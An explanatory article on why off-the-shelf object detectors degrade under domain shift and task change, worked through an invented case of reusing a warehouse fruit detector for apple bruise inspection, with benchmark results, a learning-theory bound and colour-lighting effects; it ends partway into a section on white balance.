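# Why off-the-shelf object detectors fail on new tasks: produce inspection and domain shift

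## What an object detector does and what produce inspection asks of it

An object detector is a computer vision model that finds objects of known kinds in an image. It returns a list of boxes marking where the objects are, each with a class (such as "carton" or "apple") and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Developers build detectors to spot pedestrians in front of cars, count vehicles, and monitor warehouses and orchards. Nearly all current detectors are neural networks trained on images in which people had drawn the correct boxes. Many buyers use a detector off the shelf, without training it on any images from their own site.

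A model's source domain is the images and labels it was trained on, and its target domain is the images and labels of its new task. Any difference between the two is a domain shift. Detectors often perform worse after a domain shift, but how much worse, and whether anyone notices, depends heavily on what changed.

The fruit distributor in this example is invented, as are all the numbers given for it below. It has a detector that finds cartons, crates and loose fruit in its warehouse, and staff there are happy with it. The company also runs a packing line where people pull damaged apples off a conveyor. A manager moves the detector to the line to do that job, reasoning that a model that can find fruit must be close to being able to find bad fruit.

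Wayfair's *Real-Time Package Damage Detection at Scale* presents Tarragon, a detector of the widely used YOLO ("You Only Look Once") type that flags damaged packages on a warehouse conveyor. A model trained on damaged packages is unlikely to work well on damaged apples, because a crushed cardboard corner looks very different from a bruise under red skin. Even when a system only moves between warehouses, engineers often have to mount cameras, collect and label images, and train the model again in each new environment, as Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) at Amazon report in *Enhancing Computer Vision Model Generalization in Warehouse Facilities*.

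### One image through the detector

Suppose the camera over the packing line takes a picture 1,920 pixels wide with a dozen apples in it. Software first shrinks the picture to the network's input size, often 640 by 640 pixels, and adds padding where the shape does not fit. At that size, every length is divided by three, so a bruise 24 pixels across becomes 8 pixels across. Each pixel consists of three numbers, for red, green and blue.

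The next part, the backbone, is a stack of layers, mostly convolutions, which are small filters that slide across the picture and respond to a pattern wherever it occurs. According to the architecture overview *YOLO26* (2026), the backbone of YOLO26, a detector family from Ultralytics, starts with two layers whose filters are three pixels wide and move two pixels at a time. Each of these layers therefore halves the picture's width and height. Early layers respond to edges and textures, and later layers respond to the larger patterns found in whole objects. A middle part of the detector, called the neck, then combines features from the early and later layers. *Cognitive-YOLO* (2025) explains that the early features hold information about location, the later ones hold information about meaning, and a detector needs both.

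The head turns these features into boxes. YOLO26 has three outputs, for small, medium and large objects. On a 640-pixel image, they cover grids of 80 by 80, 40 by 40 and 20 by 20 positions, or 8,400 in all. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a dense version of the head in which every position yields four numbers for a box plus one score per class. If the warehouse detector has this design, it yields seven numbers per position, four for the box and one each for carton, crate and fruit. It has no score for "bruised", even when the image shows bruised fruit.

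The grid also causes problems for small objects because its finest spacing is 8 pixels. Jocher and colleagues point out that, under a common training method, an object smaller than the spacing may have no grid position inside its box and so contribute nothing to training. YOLO26 works around this by treating tiny boxes as larger ones when it picks the positions to train.

Most of the 8,400 boxes have scores near zero. The operator sets a threshold, say 0.5, and the software discards every box below it. What remains usually includes several boxes on the same apple, because neighbouring positions respond to the same thing. Clearing the duplicates requires a measure of how far two boxes overlap, and the standard one is intersection over union (IoU):

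IoU = area that both boxes share ÷ area that the two boxes cover together

IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes. Two boxes 100 pixels square, one 20 pixels to the right of the other, share 80 × 100 = 8,000 pixels and together cover 10,000 + 10,000 − 8,000 = 12,000, so their IoU is 8,000 / 12,000, or about 0.67. The usual clean-up procedure, non-maximum suppression, keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every box of the same class whose IoU with it exceeds a set threshold, and repeats with the highest-scoring box not yet processed. If two apples lie side by side, both of their boxes are normally kept because they barely overlap.

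YOLO26 skips the clean-up by default. Jocher and colleagues train an additional head to give a single box per object, up to 300 per image, and keep the dense head with suppression for users who want slightly higher accuracy. YOLO is called a one-stage detector because it predicts boxes and classes in one pass. Older designs such as Faster R-CNN are two-stage, with one part of the network proposing regions that might hold an object and another classifying and refining them. It hardly matters to the manager which type the company bought, because both normally assign classes from a list that somebody fixed before training.

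### Scoring the boxes

Testers evaluate a detector by comparing its boxes with boxes that people drew. A predicted box counts as correct if its class matches and its IoU with the human-drawn box passes a threshold, commonly 0.5. The same position error lowers IoU much more for small targets. A box that sits 5 pixels too far to one side of a 100-pixel apple still has an IoU of 0.90, but the same error on a 10-pixel bruise gives an IoU of 0.33, which counts as a miss.

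Now suppose the company trains a version of the detector that has a class for bruised apples and tests it on 44 apples, 4 of them bruised. The detector returns six boxes labeled "bruised". Three are correct, and the other three are each on a different sound apple. The table lists all six boxes from highest to lowest confidence score, with running totals.

| Confidence score | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
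|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | 1/1 = 100% | 1/4 = 25% |
| 0.90 | yes | 2/2 = 100% | 2/4 = 50% |
| 0.80 | no | 2/3 = 67% | 2/4 = 50% |
| 0.70 | yes | 3/4 = 75% | 3/4 = 75% |
| 0.55 | no | 3/5 = 60% | 3/4 = 75% |
| 0.40 | no | 3/6 = 50% | 3/4 = 75% |

Precision is the share of alarms that are right, and recall is the share of real defects that the detector finds. With the threshold at 0.6, four boxes remain and both figures are 75%. Raising the threshold to 0.85 brings precision to 100%, but the detector then misses two of the four bruised apples, which go to the customer. The false-alarm rate is easy to confuse with precision, but it is the share of sound fruit wrongly flagged. At 0.6 the detector flags one of the 40 sound apples, so its false-alarm rate is 2.5%, although a quarter of its alarms are wrong.

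Average precision summarizes the table in one number, the area under the curve of precision against recall as the threshold falls. The two best-scoring hits each add a quarter of recall at a precision of 1, the remaining hit adds a quarter at a precision of 0.75, and the bruise that the detector never found adds nothing. The sum is 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.1875 = 0.6875, or about 69 on a scale of 0 to 100. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of this score over all classes. If the same detector scores 95 on the class "sound apple", its mAP is 82, a respectable score that overstates how well it detects bruises.

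Many papers also average the score over IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95, so loosely placed boxes lower it. *Towards Practical Precision Agriculture* (Dimitrovski, Spasev and colleagues, 2026) reports scores from about 50 to 87 on this stricter measure for detectors each trained on a single kind of fruit.

### Fixed lists and text prompts

The warehouse detector is closed-vocabulary, which means it can detect only a fixed list of classes. An open-vocabulary detector searches for whatever a text prompt names. In YOLOE-26, the open-vocabulary relative of YOLO26, a text encoder converts a phrase such as "bruised apple" into a list of numbers, and the head produces a list of the same length for each position in the image. The model multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products, and rescales the sum into a confidence score, which is high for regions whose numbers closely match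 the phrase's. Users can also supply a reference picture instead of a phrase, or no prompt, in which case the model uses a built-in vocabulary.

The manager can enter "bruised apple" as a prompt, and the model will supply the missing number. But it will return a score for any phrase, including phrases it cannot tell apart on this kind of picture, and the score is only as good as the link between words and appearance that the model learned in training. Jocher and colleagues themselves consider text prompts a poor fit for objects that are hard to describe concisely, such as new industrial defects and fine-grained biological specimens. A bruise on an apple has something in common with both. Visual prompts are meant for such cases and may do better. With either kind of prompt, a model run zero-shot, with no labelled examples from the packing line, gives the company a guess about bruises that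 it still has to check.

### What a produce inspector decides

At the end of a packing line, an inspector decides whether each apple goes into a premium box, into a cheaper grade, to a juice plant or into the waste. The decision depends on the apple's variety, size, ripeness and damage. Damage includes bruises, which are areas of crushed flesh, often under intact skin; rot, which is decay that may spread to neighbouring fruit; and scab, a fungal disease that leaves dark, rough spots. How much of each is acceptable depends on written grade standards and on the buyer.

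*System and method for produce detection and classification*, a patent from Walmart Apollo, describes manual inspection at a grocery distribution centre. An inspector opens a plastic box of strawberries, counts the berries, looks for defective ones, records the number and severity of the defects, and photographs them as evidence. Counting and identifying defects take up about half of the inspection time. The inspector can then accept or reject the whole shipment.

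Walmart Apollo had a year of inspection data covering around 20,000 defective strawberries. Its analysts found fifteen defects, and five of them (decay, bruise, discoloration, overripe soft berries and colour) accounted for 96% of the defective fruit. Even at a very large retailer, a year of records therefore included only about 800 berries with the other ten defects combined. The company added altered copies of existing images to the rarer classes. A packing house with no existing data would presumably have a harder time.

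One overhead picture shows about half of an apple's skin, and a bruise is as likely to be on the other half. Even a perfectly placed box with the correct class is therefore not enough to accept the apple. Some graders turn the fruit for this reason, and *Selective Spatio-Temporal Fruit Inspector (S²FI)* (2026) proposes a method for judging quality from fruit as it rotates.

### Finding a fruit and grading it

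Finding fruit is a complete task in itself. Dimitrovski and colleagues trained separate detectors for apples, mangoes, blueberries and strawberries, then used the apple detector to count fruit in orchard video. Their system does not grade the fruit. They had difficulty with leaves in front of the fruit, dense clusters, and the same apple appearing in successive frames.

Finding fruit and grading it require different training. When people label images for finding, every apple gets the label "fruit", whether sound, bruised or half rotten, and training penalises the network whenever it gives any of them a low fruit score. A good fruit finder therefore gives the same answer whether or not the apple is bruised. A grader's answer should change with the bruise but not with anything else, such as the apple's position or its neighbours. Although the "fruit" score is the wrong place to look for information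 about bruises, the backbone may well carry some, which would help if the company later retrained the model.

Companies that automate produce checks often separate detection from assessment. In Walmart Apollo's patent, Faster R-CNN finds rectangles that might contain a berry and passes them to a group of other networks, which have additional layers trained to classify defects. Walmart's *Eden the tech that's bringing fresher groceries to you* (2018) mentions more than a million photos behind the company's freshness algorithm. In India, Amazon (2023) announced a system that combines rule-based grading with neural networks that detect a predetermined set of defects in pictures of crates. This allows the grading rules to be changed without necessarily changing the networks.

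A grader also has to identify which kind of defect a fruit has. TOMRA's *LUCAi post-harvest sorting and grading technology*, a page about a commercial packing-line grader, shows a fruit marked by thrips, tiny insects. An older method that judged a few pixels at a time had labelled the marks as a clipper cut, a wound from the picker's tool. TOMRA instead classifies the defect from the entire fruit.

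In May 2026, the supermarket chain Albertsons took a different approach, using a tool built on Google's Gemini models, which are general-purpose and can take images as input. As Grocery Dive describes it, a worker photographs containers of strawberries with a tablet, and the tool gives deep red berries a high grade and discoloured ones a lower grade. The company's account mentions no separate stage for finding each berry, which suggests that the two-part design is common but not required. The tool still needs grading criteria, which come from Albertsons' own quality standards, and an inspector approves the result. Albertsons lists four early results, without figures: ratings that vary less between inspectors and shifts, faster decisions, more data on quality, and successful application of the company's own criteria. More consistent ratings are useful, but they aren't necessarily more accurate.

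*A Two-Stage Detection-Tracking Framework for Stable Apple Quality Inspection* (Park, Pal and Mok, 2026) is the published work closest to the manager's plan. It applies a detector trained on apples in orchards to videos of apples on industrial conveyors, with no further training. A separate classifier, trained on pictures of fresh, bruised, rotten and scabbed fruit, judges quality by labelling each apple in each frame. The apple's final label is the majority vote over the frames.

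This is not evidence that the transfer works. The conveyor videos came from YouTube and have no defect labels, and the results section lists expected results, without measurements. The stability score is one minus the number of label changes per apple divided by the number of frames, so a classifier that called every apple fresh in every frame would get a perfect 1. Park and colleagues did, however, see the need for a second model when they set out to reuse a fruit finder on a conveyor.

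### Four ways the target can differ from the source

Statistics offers a compact way to write down what changes in such a move. Let x be an image and y its correct label. (For a detector y is really a whole set of boxes and classes, but one apple with one label is enough to make the point.) The source domain is a joint distribution P_source(x, y), which gives the probability of every combination of image and label, and the target domain is another, P_target(x, y). Domain shift means that the two differ. Either distribution splits in two ways:

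P(x, y) = P(y | x) · P(x) = P(x | y) · P(y)

where P(y | x) is the probability of a label given the image, and P(x | y) the probability of an image given the label. The kinds of shift correspond to the piece that moves.

In covariate shift, the distribution of images, P(x), changes, but the distribution of labels for a given image, P(y | x), stays the same. The warehouse has daylight, dust and concrete, while the packing line has white lamps, wet apples and black rollers. An apple is still "fruit" in both places, but the network may not have been trained on pictures like these.

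In label shift, the frequency of each class, P(y), changes while the appearance of each class, P(x | y), stays the same. The version of the detector that has learned to flag bruised apples had a recall of 75%, a false-alarm rate of 2.5% and a precision of 75% in a test where 4 of 44 apples were bruised. In the next lot (a batch from one grower, variety and harvest), 40 of 4,000 apples are bruised. The detector, the camera and the appearance of a bruise are unchanged, so the recall and false-alarm rate stay the same. The detector finds 30 of the bruised apples and wrongly flags 99 of the 3,960 sound ones, which lowers its precision to 23%.

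With concept shift, the set of labels stays the same but the same image should receive a different one, so P(y | x) changes. Suppose the line already sorts apples into "accept" and "reject" for a buyer who tolerates small scab spots, and the company then signs a contract with a buyer who does not. An image of an apple with small scab spots, which was correctly labelled "accept" for the first buyer, should be labelled "reject" for the second. *Feature Based Methods in Domain Adaptation for Object Detection* (Mohamadi, Keyvanrad and Mohammadi, 2024) calls this conditional shift and uses "concept shift" for drift over time. Its definition of conditional shift also requires the overall proportions of labels to stay fixed, but a stricter buyer would normally change them because more apples would be rejected. Moving a detector to a new setting tends to involve more than one of the textbook types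 of shift.

Mohamadi and colleagues suggest reweighting or normalising features for covariate shift and estimating the new class proportions for label shift. When the relation between image and label has changed, they suggest retraining or adjustments specific to the new domain.

All of that assumes that the source and target share a set of labels. Under task change, they do not. The manager caused a task change by moving a detector whose labels were "carton", "crate" and "fruit" to a line that needs "accept" and "reject". P_source(reject | x) is undefined, and adjusting the lamps or class proportions cannot define it. Somebody therefore has to write a rule that translates the old labels into the new ones, and the obvious rule is to accept whatever the detector calls fruit. If 2% of the apples in a lot are damaged, a detector that finds every apple will then be right about 98% of them, but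 its recall on damaged fruit will be zero.

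## Change in the images versus change in the task

Moving the warehouse detector to the packing line changes both the images and the task. Researchers have had far more success handling changes in the images than changes in the task. Detectors trained on very large image collections now lose little accuracy when everyday objects appear in an unusual style, but they still do badly on many specialised classes without labelled examples.

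### Everyday objects in unfamiliar pictures

Developers have long compared detectors on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with 80 labelled classes, including dogs, cars and apples. In *COCO-O*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested how well detectors maintain their COCO scores on other kinds of picture. They searched the web for combinations such as "cartoon + dog + car" and collected 6,782 images of six types: bad weather, paintings, handicrafts, cartoons, tattoos and sketches. The move from COCO to COCO-O is close to a pure covariate shift because the classes are still COCO's 80, and a dog made of folded paper still counts as a dog.

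Faster R-CNN, the two-stage detector in Walmart Apollo's strawberry patent, scored 37.4 mAP on COCO and 16.4 on COCO-O. Mao and colleagues had ranked COCO-O's six image styles by how much of an object's colour, texture and shape they preserve. The detector's scores fall in the same order, from 25.1 on images with rain, snow and fog to 9.8 on sketches.

A detector that does better on COCO usually does better on COCO-O as well, so a high COCO-O score may only mean that the detector is good in general. To separate the two, Mao and colleagues fitted a straight line to the scores of 11 older detectors. Each extra point on COCO went with about 0.45 of a point on COCO-O. They then defined a measure of how far a detector departs from that trend:

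effective robustness = COCO-O mAP − 0.45 × COCO mAP

Faster R-CNN's effective robustness is 16.4 − 0.45 × 37.4, or about −0.4, so it falls almost exactly on the line. More advanced necks and heads made little difference. One neck raised the COCO score by 0.6 but lowered the COCO-O score by 1.3, so anyone testing only on COCO would have considered it an improvement. Changing the backbone helped more, and the best one tested in Faster R-CNN brought its effective robustness to 4.3.

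Those results are now mainly of historical interest. In November 2025 Meta released SAM 3, a model that takes a short noun phrase, such as "striped cat", and finds every matching object in an image. Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025) report in *SAM 3* that the model scores 56.4 on COCO and 55.7 on COCO-O. They also tested a small version of GroundingDINO, an older open-vocabulary detector. The table applies the 2023 formula to both models.

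| Detector | COCO | COCO-O | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, standard backbone | 37.4 | 16.4 | −0.4 |
| Faster R-CNN, best backbone tried | 45.6 | 24.9 | 4.3 |
| GroundingDINO, small version | 45.7 | 35.3 | 14.7 |
| SAM 3 | 56.4 | 55.7 | 30.3 |

The two detectors in the middle have almost the same score on COCO but differ by ten points on COCO-O, so a buyer could not have predicted from their COCO scores which would work better on unusual images.

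The training data probably explain most of the difference. Faster R-CNN learned from COCO's photographs. SAM 3's training set includes 5.2 million images labelled with 4 million different phrases, and a larger set that software labelled without human help. Meta deliberately drew the 5.2 million images from many kinds of media, so they may already include cartoon dogs. If so, Meta dealt with the shift largely by widening the source domain to include most of the target.

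Narrow training can also undo some of this. OWLv2, another open-vocabulary detector in Carion and colleagues' comparison, scored 38.2 on COCO and 42.4 on COCO-O. Its higher score on the odd pictures shows that the relative difficulty of the two sets varies between models. A version partly trained on LVIS, a more detailed set of labels for COCO's own photographs, scored 46.1 on COCO but only 23.9 on COCO-O. The two versions may differ in other ways, but we would expect this pattern if extra training on one kind of photograph made the detector more dependent on it.

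The change in the images on the packing line is much milder than the change from a photograph to a tattoo, so a broadly trained model will probably still find apples there. The company's own detector might miss them if it learned its three classes from a few thousand warehouse pictures, since that would make it more like the Faster R-CNN of 2023 than SAM 3.

### Unfamiliar classes

*Roboflow100-VL* (Robicheaux, Popov and colleagues, 2025) brings together 100 datasets, with 564 classes in total, from Roboflow Universe, a website where people share labelled images from practical computer vision projects. The subjects range from wildlife to X-rays, and the tasks include finding defects and telling soft plastic from paper. The team spent 1,693 hours labelling, reviewing and preparing the images.

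They then tested detectors in three settings. In the zero-shot tests, a detector received only the names of the classes. In the ten-example tests, it also received images containing ten labelled instances of each class. For full training, they trained a separate copy of the detector on each dataset's whole training set. The table shows the results for GroundingDINO, which scored best overall of the models tested in the first two settings, and for YOLOv8n, the smallest model in a YOLO family from 2023.

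| Detector and training | Flora and fauna | Industrial | Medical | All 100 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GroundingDINO, zero-shot | 28.2 | 10.3 | 2.1 | 15.7 |
| GroundingDINO, ten examples per class | 40.8 | 37.5 | 17.9 | 33.3 |
| YOLOv8n, ten examples per class | 21.9 | 23.9 | 11.8 | 20.1 |
| YOLOv8n, a tenth of the training images | 41.1 | 50.4 | 28.7 | 38.7 |
| YOLOv8n, all training images | 53.3 | 64.0 | 49.2 | 54.9 |

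The zero-shot score of 15.7 is probably not due to blurred objects or inconsistent labels, at least for most of the benchmark. The bottom row shows that a small real-time detector reached 54.9 on the same test images, and slightly larger YOLO models reached about 56. The images must therefore contain enough information to tell the objects apart, and the labels must be consistent enough for a network to learn them.

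GroundingDINO scored only 10.3 on the industrial datasets without examples, yet they were the easiest group for YOLOv8n once it had trained on them. The zero-shot score seems to depend more on whether the model's earlier training connected the class name with the object's appearance than on how hard the object is to see. Apple grading involves a familiar fruit and an unfamiliar defect, so the manager might reasonably expect a model to do much better on "apple" than on "bruise".

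However, each dataset's test images come from the same collection as the images used for full training, and so often from the same cameras and places, an advantage that a real packing line may not offer. The figure of 54.9 shows how well a detector can learn a task when the kind of image stays the same. It is also an average on the strict measure, which gives higher scores for tightly fitting boxes, and the company can't tell from it how many bruised apples would get through.

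SAM 3 coped well with changed images but poorly with new tasks. It lost less than a point between COCO and COCO-O, but Carion and colleagues report a zero-shot score of only 15.2 on Roboflow100-VL. They consider some of the benchmark's specialised prompts outside the model's current scope. Fine-tuning on ten examples per class raised its score to 36.5, slightly above GroundingDINO's. Teams in a 2025 competition on 20 of the benchmark's datasets did better still with the same number of examples.

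### Choosing a detector by its COCO score

Buyers often compare detectors by their COCO scores because suppliers publish them. These scores are of little use for predicting how well a detector will handle a change of task. SAM 3 scores more than ten points higher than the small GroundingDINO on COCO, but half a point lower than GroundingDINO in zero-shot tests on Roboflow100-VL.

Full training also shrinks the differences between models. Robicheaux and colleagues measured six YOLO models whose COCO scores ranged from 37.4 to 51.5. After training on each of the 100 datasets, they averaged between 54.9 and 56.5. Their ranking hardly changed, but the gap between the highest and lowest scores fell from about 14 points to 1.6. Robicheaux and colleagues suspect that the newer YOLO models are overfitted to COCO, meaning that their developers tuned the designs to its particular images. Another possible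 reason is that a small model is enough for most of these datasets, which average about 1,600 images each.

A gap of 1.6 points between models is too small to guide a company with a single packing line. When Robicheaux and colleagues repeated the ten-example training of YOLOv8n ten times with different random seeds, its score on a typical dataset varied with a standard deviation of about 2.3 points. The scoring software also made a bigger difference than the choice of model. YOLO's own program gave the same detectors scores 2.0 to 3.4 points higher than the standard COCO program did, so two suppliers' figures are hard to compare unless both used the same software.

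The kind of detector mattered somewhat. The larger of two versions of LW-DETR, a detector built on a transformer (a type of network that relates all parts of an image to one another), averaged 59.4. But the gain from changing detectors was much smaller than the 39-point gap between GroundingDINO without examples and YOLOv8n with full training. The company would almost certainly gain more from labelling images of its own apples than from looking for a detector with a better COCO score.

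### Were the classes unfairly hard?

Robicheaux and colleagues chose their datasets so that a model could not solve them from class names alone. They removed datasets with common classes and looked for ambiguous names, such as "button", which could belong to a shirt or a machine. Some class names are acronyms, and others depend on context, like "block" and "set" in volleyball. The 15.7 is therefore an average over tasks they picked partly because prompts fail on them, not the expected score on a new task.

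The selection clearly affects the scores. On ODinW-13, a group of 13 datasets with more familiar classes from the same website, GroundingDINO scores 49.2 and SAM 3 scores 61.0. "Bruised apple" is plain English, so the manager's prompt may well do better than the Roboflow100-VL average.

Obscure class names do not seem to be the whole problem, because explaining the classes helped one model but not another in one test. Robicheaux and colleagues took two general-purpose models that accept both text and images, and replaced the class names with written instructions of the kind that human labellers receive. The score of Qwen2.5-VL, from the Chinese company Alibaba, rose from 5.4 to 7.4, but the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 13.3 to 6.1.

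Newer models use explanations better. Gare, Peri and colleagues (2026), in *DetPO*, tested Gemini 3 Pro on 20 of the datasets. It scored 21.9 from class names alone, 23.0 with instructions added, and 23.9 with both instructions and example pictures. From class names alone, GroundingDINO scored 16.8 and SAM 3 16.3 on the same datasets.

Gare and colleagues then automated the writing of the instructions. In their method, the model describes a class from a few labelled examples and searches for it in those same images. The method then shows the model its worst false alarms and misses, and the model narrows the description after a false alarm or broadens it after a miss. In a volleyball dataset, the description of a serve came to include the player's position behind the service line, which distinguishes a serve from an attack at the net. With such prompts and a second model to rescore the boxes,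 Gemini 3 Pro reached 26.4. The same procedure could produce a better prompt for bruises, but it would still need labelled apples, and on average it recovered only part of what full training offers.

Example pictures alone do not reliably replace words either. MQ-GLIP, an open-vocabulary detector that accepts both, scored 12.0 on Roboflow100-VL from class names and 6.2 from images. YOLOE, the predecessor of the YOLOE-26 model that the manager might use, scored higher from images in Gare and colleagues' tests on the 20 datasets, with 13.2 compared with 9.2 from names.

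Very different kinds of error can also produce a low zero-shot score. *WasteBench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting rubbish on conveyors and in other settings, includes two sets of zero-shot results for YOLOE. With a threshold of 0.25, about half or more of its boxes were correct on average, but it found less than 5% of the objects. On a packing line, such a detector would give few false alarms but miss nearly every bruised apple, and a manager who checked only the flagged apples could easily think it was working.

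### When the view itself is unfamiliar

Another limitation of Roboflow100-VL as a test of task change is that it changes the images too. Some of its images are X-rays or aerial photographs, and a model may fail on them because of the view, the class name or both.

*Promptable Concept Segmentation from Above* (Dabaja and Celik, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of the view. It tested SAM 3 on aerial and satellite images, using ordinary class names such as "vehicle", "ship" and "baseball field". On a set of 20 classes, SAM 3 scored 11.67 from the names alone, which was still better than the other open-vocabulary models tested, including GroundingDINO and OWLv2.

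They also gave SAM 3 a box around one real example of each class in the image it was searching, and its score rose to 67.35. The comparison favours the box method, because the example itself counts towards the score and SAM 3 searched only for classes that were present. Those advantages probably don't account for a gap of more than 55 points. SAM 3 seems able to recognise that two objects seen from above are alike, but not to tell which word describes them.

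In another test, Dabaja and Celik had SAM 3 choose which of 30 labels best described a whole aerial photograph. When it chose by its score for whether each thing was present, it got all 390 parking lots right and none of the 240 churches. They suggest that the model learned the word "church" mostly from steeples and facades, which are hard to see from above, but they did not examine the model's internal features to check.

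SAM 3 fails on churches seen from the air, even though the correct label has not changed. This seriously limits the encouraging results from COCO-O, because being robust to paintings and cartoons does not make a model robust to every change in the images. The packing-line camera also looks down from above, but an apple looks much the same from above as from the side, so the viewpoint should matter less there than it does with churches.

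### Where the zero-shot gap stands in late 2026

The general-purpose models have improved a great deal since Robicheaux and colleagues ran their tests. Roboflow's *Object Detection Benchmark*, updated in October 2026, gives such models an image and a list of class names, with no examples. The classes include "banana tree", "pill" and a surface defect, "solar panel hot spot". OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra scored 84.7 with little reasoning time, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 85.1 with more.

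These scores count a box as correct if its IoU is at least 0.5. Under the stricter averaging that Roboflow100-VL uses, the two results are 63.6 and 68.2. The difference between these scores and 15.7 still doesn't measure progress, because the images and classes are different. None of the late-2026 models appears to have a published score on Roboflow100-VL.

Part of the improvement seems to be in handling crowded scenes and longer descriptions. *GroundAnything* (Yu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with GroundingDINO, using a score that combines precision and recall. GPT-6 Astra scored slightly higher on COCO's everyday objects (62.75 to 60.56), but much higher on densely packed objects (65.04 to 24.92) and on finding a particular object from a description (78.91 to 50.43). Finding the one apple with a brown patch near its stem in a tray full of apples would use both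 abilities.

Zero-shot scores of around 15 are therefore still a fair guide to GroundingDINO and SAM 3 on specialised classes, but are probably far too low for the best general-purpose models. The manager has good reason to try one of the general-purpose models on some photographs of bruised apples. In Roboflow's tests, GPT-6.1 Terra took about 14 seconds per image, which might be fine for spot checks but is much too slow to sort every apple on the conveyor. It might be more useful for drawing draft labels, which people could correct and use to train a faster detector.

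### A limit on the error after a move

A result in learning theory helps to explain why the two problems behave so differently. Shai Ben-David, John Blitzer and colleagues gave it its best-known form in *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010). They proved it for binary classification, in which every image gets one of two labels:

target error ≤ source error + ½ × divergence + λ

The error in each domain is the share of its images that a classifier labels wrongly. The other two terms depend on the set of classifiers that the training method could produce.

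The divergence is based on how often two classifiers from that set disagree with each other on source images, and how often they disagree on target images. It is twice the largest gap between those two rates, over all possible pairs. It depends only on the images, and is zero if the two domains have the same distribution of images. The last term, λ (lambda), is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single classifier in the set can achieve. It is small if one classifier performs well on both domains.

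The proof is short. Call the company's classifier h, and the one with the lowest combined error h*.

1. On a target image, h can only be wrong if h* is wrong or the two disagree. The target error of h is therefore at most the target error of h* plus their rate of disagreement on target images.
2. By the definition of divergence, they disagree on target images at most ½ × divergence more often than on source images.
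3. On a source image, they can only disagree if at least one of them is wrong. Their rate of disagreement there is at most the source error of h plus the source error of h*.

Adding these up gives the source error of h, half the divergence and the two errors of h*, which together are λ.

The result is useful for thinking about one apple with one label, but it doesn't apply directly to a detector, and mAP is not an error rate.

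Suppose the camera, lamps and apples are identical in the old job and the new one, and 5% of the apples have a visible bruise. The positive label in the old job was "fruit", which applied to every apple, but in the new job it is "accept", which applies only to sound apples. The company keeps its old classifier, which gives every apple the positive label.

The source error is zero, because every apple is a fruit. The divergence is also zero, because the images have not changed. The target error is 5%, because the classifier accepts every bruised apple.

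λ is the lowest combined error a single classifier can achieve on the two jobs. The classifier can label every sound apple positive, which is correct in both. Labeling a bruised apple positive is wrong in the new job, and labeling it negative is wrong in the old one. Each bruised apple therefore adds one mistake, so λ is 5%. The bound is then 0 + 0 + 5% = 5%, exactly the error the company gets.

The added error comes entirely from λ. The new pictures are already identical to the old ones, so trying to match them more closely would not help. A larger network wouldn't reduce λ either, because the two sets of labels contradict each other on the bruised apples.

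Suppose instead that the company already had a good bruise classifier and replaced only the lamps, which would change the images but not the task. A bruised apple would be "reject" under either set of lamps, and one classifier could probably learn to handle both, so λ would be small. The divergence might be large, and the company could try to reduce its effect with better lighting or more varied training pictures. But a large divergence would not prove that the classifier had got worse, because the bound only limits how bad the error can be.

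Whether a detector can learn a task is a separate question from whether λ is small. In the apple example, a perfect bruise classifier may well exist, just as YOLOv8n could learn most of the tasks in Roboflow100-VL. Its target error would be zero, but its source error would be 5% because it would not label bruised apples as fruit. The bound would guarantee only a target error of 10% or less. The source error shouldn't matter to the company, which no longer needs that output to mean "fruit". Keeping the old labels in the new task's training set would teach the classifier to accept bruised apples.

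Engineers can estimate the divergence from unlabelled pictures of the old and new sites, but in this example they would find nothing wrong. To discover the 5%, somebody has to inspect some of the apples and record which ones the company should reject.

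## How lighting, cameras and training alter colour cues

New lamps over a packing line change the colour of the apples in the image, even though the apples themselves are the same. Colour correction in the camera is meant to remove this shift but sometimes makes it worse. Training can make a detector less sensitive to lighting, but a detector that doesn't use colour at all can't tell a ripe apple from an unripe one of the same shape.

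### From lamp to pixel

A colour camera measures light through red, green and blue filters. For each filter k, the raw number at a pixel is

C_k = ∫ E(w) · R(w) · S_k(w) dw

where w is the wavelength, E(w) is the amount of light from the lamp at that wavelength, R(w) is the share of it that the apple's skin reflects, and S_k(w) is the sensor's response through filter k. Only R(w) belongs to the apple. A lamp with twice as much blue light raises the blue number exactly as much as a skin that reflects twice as much blue, so nobody can tell the two apart from one pixel. (The formula is for matt skin. On a wet or waxed apple, some light bounces straight off the surface and leaves a highlight in the lamp's own colour.)

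If a change of lamp scales the light by about the same proportion at every wavelength that one filter lets through, it multiplies that filter's colour channel by a constant. *Planckian Jitter* (Zini, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2022) uses this approximation to relight training pictures. It multiplies the three channels by the colour of a glowing body at a temperature between 3,000 and 15,000 kelvin, which ranges from orange to blue. The approximation is less accurate for lamps whose light has narrow peaks, such as many LEDs.

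Take a pixel of apple skin with red, green and blue values of 180, 120 and 60. Its hue is its position on a colour wheel, with red at 0 degrees, yellow at 60 and green at 120. When red is the largest value and blue the smallest,

hue = 60 × (green − blue) ÷ (red − blue)

which gives 60 × 60 ÷ 120 = 30 degrees. Suppose the company counts an apple as ripe if its hue is below 33 degrees. It then installs bluer lamps, which multiply the channels by 0.85, 1.0 and 1.2. The pixel becomes (153, 120, 72), and its hue is 60 × 48 ÷ 81, or about 36 degrees. The same ripe apple now counts as unripe.

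A change of lamps is normally a covariate shift for the whole picture, but it is a concept shift for a simple colour threshold, which judges each pixel separately. The pixel value (153, 120, 72) came from an unripe apple under the old lamps and comes from a ripe one under the new lamps. A neural network can do better, but only if something else in the picture, such as a white tray, shows the colour of the light and the network has learned to use it.

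### White balance and compression

White balance is a camera correction meant to remove the lamp's colour. Dividing by the three factors in the example would recover (180, 120, 60), but the camera usually has to estimate those factors from the picture. One classic method, grey world, assumes that the average colour of a scene is grey and scales the channels until the picture's average is grey.

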